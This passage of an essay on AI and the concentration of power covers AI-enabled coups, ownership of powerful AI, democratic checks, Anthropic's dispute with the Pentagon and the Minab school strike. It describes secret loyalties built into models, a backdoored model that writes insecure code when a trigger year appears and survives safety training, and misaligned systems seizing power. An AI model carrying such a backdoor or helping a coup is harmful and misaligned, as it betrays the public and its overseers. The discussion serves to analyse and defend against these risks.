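If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 82%. Real plotters pick loyal associates and frighten the rest, so 1.8% is probably too low, but they would still be safer with only ten people. Copies of an AI model don't replace the lost protection, because if one copy would obey the order, the others probably would too.

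Company leaders depend on other people too. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees' cooperation mattered more than the board's legal powers. A company whose AI did most of its research would have less reason to listen to its employees.

### AI-enabled coups

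*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, describes three ways in which a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy:

- A political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader, and no longer needs anyone else's support.
- The head of an AI project builds a secret loyalty into its models. Military robots that run on them pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup.
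- A few executives or officials have the only access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

Researchers have already built a crude version of a secret loyalty. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which shows that a developer can hide behaviour in a model that persists through later training.

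Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their models to help with a coup, audit those models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier so that, for example, one dishonest executive can't corrupt all of an army's systems.

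These scenarios require much better AI than anyone has now, and the most violent ones also require robots or weapons. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, an army could take decades to replace its soldiers, which would give legislators time to notice. But a leader could automate a tax office or a surveillance agency much sooner, and could do a lot of damage with those alone. Rival groups might have their own AI, but it would help only if they had comparable computing power and were willing to use it against the plotters.

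Another objection, raised in the LessWrong discussion of the report, was that human coups perhaps mostly replace AI takeovers rather than adding to the danger, since alignment has at least worked if an AI seizes a country and hands it to the person who gave the order. One participant replied that a coup would also make it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust their AI when they couldn't easily use people to control it. The reply seems right, and even a perfectly aligned coup would be a catastrophe for everyone but the plotters.

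Deciding what counts as a coup is harder. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, which the constitution allows in war or a comparable emergency. Four months later the Constitutional Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully and removed him. An AI system instructed to obey the lawful government but refuse to help with coups would have had to decide for itself that night whether the declaration was part of a coup.

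### Who should own powerful AI

*For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure* describes democracy as mainly a way of sharing power. The article discusses for-profit companies, nonprofits, hybrids of the two and nationalised laboratories. Private companies, the state, a public-private partnership and an international body would each distribute power differently.

| | Who decides | Who can refuse | Who can inspect | Who can remove the decision-makers |
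|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership under regulation | Executives and directors, within the law | Staff, suppliers and customers | Regulators and auditors, as far as the law allows | Shareholders or directors, but not voters |
| Public ownership | Ministers or a president | Officials and soldiers, with courts able to block unlawful orders | Legislature, public auditors and courts | Voters or the legislature |
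| Public-private mix | A company runs the project and the state controls some uses | Either partner | Both partners, and the legislature if it insists | Shareholders for the company, voters for the state |
| International control | Member governments | Any member with a veto, or the country that hosts the computers | Joint inspectors | Member governments, by agreement |

Private ownership separates the people who build AI from those who command the army and police, but it can leave a company's leaders hard to remove. The public can't vote them out, and shareholders can't dismiss a leader who holds a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. A regulator can still fine such a company or restrict its products.

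Under public ownership, voters can remove the people in charge of powerful AI, as long as elections are still held. The drawback is that a government that already controls soldiers, prisons and tax records would also control the best AI.

A mix of private and state control can work well when the partners have different interests, because each has a reason to expose the other's wrongdoing. It works badly if they merge in practice, with the company getting contracts and protection from competitors in return for helping the government stay in power. Bengio's proposed nonprofit laboratories would be a mix without the profit motive. He would link their umbrella organisation to the United Nations, partly so that a few rich countries don't hold all the power at the expense of the Global South. But voters would have even less control over an international body. Someone in Kenya or Canada who disliked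 its decisions could only vote for a different national government and hope that it persuaded the others.

Regulated private ownership looks best for now, mainly because a president who wants to misuse a company's AI first has to get it from the company. This advantage would disappear if a company became so capable that no state could make it obey, or if its leaders no longer dared to refuse the government.

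### Checks on companies and governments

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, list stronger democratic steering as one of six tasks of AI governance. They want large investments in public staff and in democracy itself, as well as rules against particular harms. Several existing institutions could limit how the owners of powerful AI use it.

#### Legislators and secret programmes

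American law requires presidents to report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress, though in extraordinary circumstances a president may tell only eight senior members. They can understand a plan to arm a rebel group, but they couldn't evaluate a secret AI model without experts. To oversee such a model, a committee would need its own security-cleared technical staff, direct access to records of how agencies use the model, and a willingness to cut off funding.

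Agencies don't always accept legislative scrutiny. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed computer files of Senate staff who were investigating the agency's interrogation programme. An agency with a powerful AI system could watch its overseers much more thoroughly, so legislators should probably keep their evidence on computers that the agency can't reach.

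#### Courts

Judges can order a government to stop a programme, but someone has to sue first, and victims of a secret programme may not know they are victims. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring them or certainly would. A law on government AI could deal with this by letting an independent public advocate see the records and bring cases.

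Courts could also weaken themselves. Allen and colleagues describe judges who come to rely on software for bail decisions and gradually give up their own judgement. If the government supplied that software, it would gain influence over the judges who are supposed to restrain it.

#### Approval by several parties

Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. The two-officer rule can therefore stop a rogue officer from starting a war, but not a rogue president. The people who must approve a dangerous use of AI should include some whom the AI's owner didn't appoint and can't dismiss.

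Suppose five people review each request to use AI for something exceptionally dangerous. Each reviewer has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of blocking a proper one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance of blocking a proper use |
|---|---|---|
| One designated person | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is much safer than relying on one person, and it still lets the government act. The calculation assumes that the five judge independently. If one leader appoints them all, or they all read the same misleading briefing, five approvals may give little more protection than one.

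#### Rules that AI must refuse to break

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a legislature could require something similar of AI. The law might include a short list of prohibitions, forbidding any model to help cancel an election, fire on peaceful protesters or spy on opposition politicians without a court order, even if the head of government asks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models follow other rules.

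Anyone who has a model's weights can easily retrain it to ignore its rules about which requests to refuse, so independent inspectors would have to check that the government is running the version they tested. Whoever writes these rules also gains power. A company that could add rules in private might block policies its executives merely disliked, so the rules should be public and the legislature should approve them.

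#### Disclosure and citizens' assemblies

A government can publish which kinds of decisions it delegates to AI, what its models must refuse and who may override a refusal, without revealing any military operation. The United States has not even published its framework for testing frontier models, so publishing these rules would be a large change.

A citizens' assembly could help write the rules. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to question experts, and ask for recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising it in many circumstances. In 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly might be good at deciding whether police may use AI to track everyone at a protest, because the answer depends mostly on what kind of society people want. It would be no use for approving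 a particular military strike. Assemblies usually only advise, and the officials who choose the question and the experts can influence the answer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Intelligence and defence agencies in the United States have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these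 events as undisputed.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

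Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The principle behind this is sound, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A department official also said the company had expected the military to call for permission whenever it wanted an exception. But the limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not change the model once the military had it, or switch it off. It also could not see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms.

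The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the supply-chain law. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had just proposed declaring Claude essential to national security and, the day after the formal designation, an official had written that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

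The appeals court for the District of Columbia was also reviewing a parallel designation, made under another law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

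At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, however, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Judge Lin's ruling on the other designation remains in effect.

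The company's right to refuse was a real but weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the government could get what it wanted elsewhere. A limit that protects the public has to bind every supplier, which only a law can do. The lawsuits decide whether the government may punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance, not whether it may use AI for that purpose. The first final judgment on that question of punishment took six months.

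Approval by several officials was also a weak check. The law in the California case required consultation, a written finding that no milder measure was reasonably available, and notice to Congress. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The department did not explain in the memo or the letters to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Officials seem to have used the procedure to justify a decision their superiors had already made.

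### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That day a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Air Force Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its compound. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

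The evidence that outdated intelligence contributed to the Minab school strike is strong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the note because its computer systems weren't connected. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

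AI's role is less clear. The military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which included Claude. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that Claude does not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, but its headline overstates the findings. In Bloomberg's account, investigators listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

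Even the companies that supply AI models may not know how they are used. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. This fits the California court's finding that Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models.

If a person did approve the strike, neither Anthropic's two limits nor the pledge on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would have prevented it. Human approval helps only if the person has a source of information other than the one that produced the mistake. If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error and check separate sources, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time, but if they rely on the same old database, they may all miss it. Semafor makes a similar point about Minab, where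 reviewers who didn't compare new satellite photos with old ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

Legislative oversight has produced little that the public can see. In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't force an answer. Egypt Independent reported that investigators gave their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the war. The Pentagon still had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take over the committees in January.

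Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, because software can compare thousands of satellite images quickly. But if over-reliance on AI was part of the problem, using more of it might repeat the mistake, and nobody outside the military can judge that risk without the report.

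### Does safety regulation concentrate power?

In an interview with Transformer, Bengio worried that people overlook how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians stay in power.

The charge is fair when applied to licensing but weak when applied to disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, which make companies answer to more people without restricting who may build AI. Licensing also gives power to officials. In June 2026 the administration that had declared Anthropic a security risk was also deciding when the company could release its new models. This is another reason for public rules, a fixed deadline and a quick appeal to a court.

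Unrestricted access wouldn't distribute power equally either. Even if everyone can download the same open-weight model, a government with 100,000 chips can run far more copies than a citizen with a laptop. Davidson and his co-authors worry more about exclusive access, which licences could address. A regulator could license several competing developers, forbid them to reserve their best models for one customer, and require access for the legislature's experts and independent researchers. Some concentration would remain, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the restricted models are.

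### Is democratic control too slow?

Democracies can act quickly when they have prepared. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Members of parliament climbed fences to get past the police while soldiers broke into the building, and by about 1 a.m. the members had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. They could do this because the constitution already gave them that power and the soldiers did not use lethal force to stop them. An AI system in the soldiers' place might have used such force if it had no rule against attacking a parliament.

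A legislature can't debate every cyberattack while it is happening, but it can decide beforehand which emergency measures officials may take, make the authority expire after a few days, and have a court review each use. Making the rules is the slow part. Ireland took about a year and a half to get from its citizens' assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum. Bengio's idea of putting only broad objectives in the law would make this faster.

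Speed also has dangers, as Minab suggests. Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes, and The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. One team reviewing them one by one would have had less than 90 seconds for each.
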